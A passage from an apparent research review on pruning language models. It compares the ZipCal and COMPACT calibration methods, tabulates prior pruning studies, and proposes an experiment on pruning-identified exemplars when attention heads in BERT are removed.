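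The benefit may also have other causes. The entropy of the calibration text, which is higher when its tokens are spread more evenly over the vocabulary, predicted how well a compressed model performed (r = 0.94), but the number of rare tokens did not. ZipCal also chooses longer texts than COLA, a slower method that uses the model to select texts. Models pruned with Wanda scored 0.5 points higher on average with ZipCal's texts than with COLA's, but 2.9 points lower when Monaco and colleagues cut every text to 64 tokens.

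Kwek and Yin (2025), in *COMPACT*, take nearly the opposite approach. They delete the rarest tokens from the model's vocabulary, so it has to build some rare words from shorter pieces. They then decide which neurons to delete from the MLP layers, using this score:

I_k = Σ w(t) a_k(t)²

Here a_k(t) is the activation of neuron k on calibration token t. The weight w(t) is 0 if Kwek and Yin deleted that token from the vocabulary and 1 otherwise. They argue that rare tokens contribute little to benchmark performance.

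When Kwek and Yin removed 11 per cent of the parameters from Qwen 2.5-0.5B, a small language model, it kept 97.7 per cent of its average score on seven benchmarks. Four other methods that removed 9 to 11 per cent kept between 74 and 84 per cent. The model's score on school mathematics problems fell more sharply than its average, from 34.9 to 28.7 per cent. Kwek and Yin did not report perplexity, a measure based on average loss, because a smaller vocabulary lowers it and makes the comparison unfair. Their results therefore don't show how well the model handles text with many rare words.

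The two methods weight errors differently. Suppose a neuron is active only on drug names. ZipCal would probably include more drug names in the calibration text, which would raise the neuron's score. If those names were among the tokens that Kwek and Yin delete, the neuron would score zero under COMPACT. Pruning the neuron may be a good choice for an assistant that answers everyday questions, but a bad one for software that reads prescriptions. Both papers evaluate their methods mainly by average benchmark scores, which do not measure that difference.

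### From weights to heads

None of these pruning studies removes individual attention heads.

| Study | What it removes | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Hooker and colleagues | Individual weights | Image classifiers |
| Tran and colleagues | Individual weights | Face and image classifiers |
| Tropeano and colleagues | Individual weights | BERT and a BiLSTM |
| Biswas | Individual weights | Small traffic classifiers |
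| Monaco and colleagues | Individual weights; with one method, neurons and whole attention modules | Large language models |
| Kwek and Yin | Vocabulary entries and neurons | Small and large language models |

Michel, Voita, Gupta and their colleagues did remove heads, but they reported averaged scores.

The weight studies support the point that many predictions can change even when average accuracy changes little. This can happen with any change to a model, including removing heads. Tran and colleagues' formula also applies to heads in principle, because deleting a head is equivalent to setting its output matrix to zero. But this is a large change to a small set of weights, so the terms the formula leaves out may matter. The formula also uses the greatest curvature in any direction, which may have little to do with the effect of removing a particular head.

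The studies provide much weaker evidence about which examples a model would handle worse if it lost whole heads. About two thirds of the weights that Tropeano and colleagues could prune in BERT are in its MLP layers. Removing 20 per cent of the weights in every layer probably leaves most of BERT's 144 heads working, though less accurately, whereas removing 20 per cent of the heads would delete about 29 of them completely. The BiLSTM also had PIEs, even though it has no attention heads.

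The closest evidence comes from 2SSP, the method in Monaco and colleagues' study that removes whole attention modules. Most of the compression methods they tested worked about as well with 16-token calibration texts as with 2,048-token ones, but 2SSP needed the longest texts. They attribute this to attention's role in connecting distant parts of a text. The result also fits Olsson and colleagues' findings about induction heads, which have little to match in a short text.

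ZipCal's advantage did not carry over reliably to 2SSP either. It averaged 44.9 on the benchmarks when the calibration text came from one subject area at a time, compared with 46.3 for COLA. It matched COLA when the text combined several areas. Calibration text that helps Wanda choose individual weights may therefore work poorly for choosing which parts of the attention layers to keep.

To test heads directly, one could remove the heads with the lowest average scores from 30 trained copies of BERT and find the PIEs. One could then return to the original copies, prune individual weights until overall accuracy fell by the same amount, and compare the new PIEs with the first set. If the two sets were nearly identical, those texts would probably be sensitive to any damage. Texts whose predictions changed only when the heads were removed would be better candidates for cases that the average score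 had hidden.
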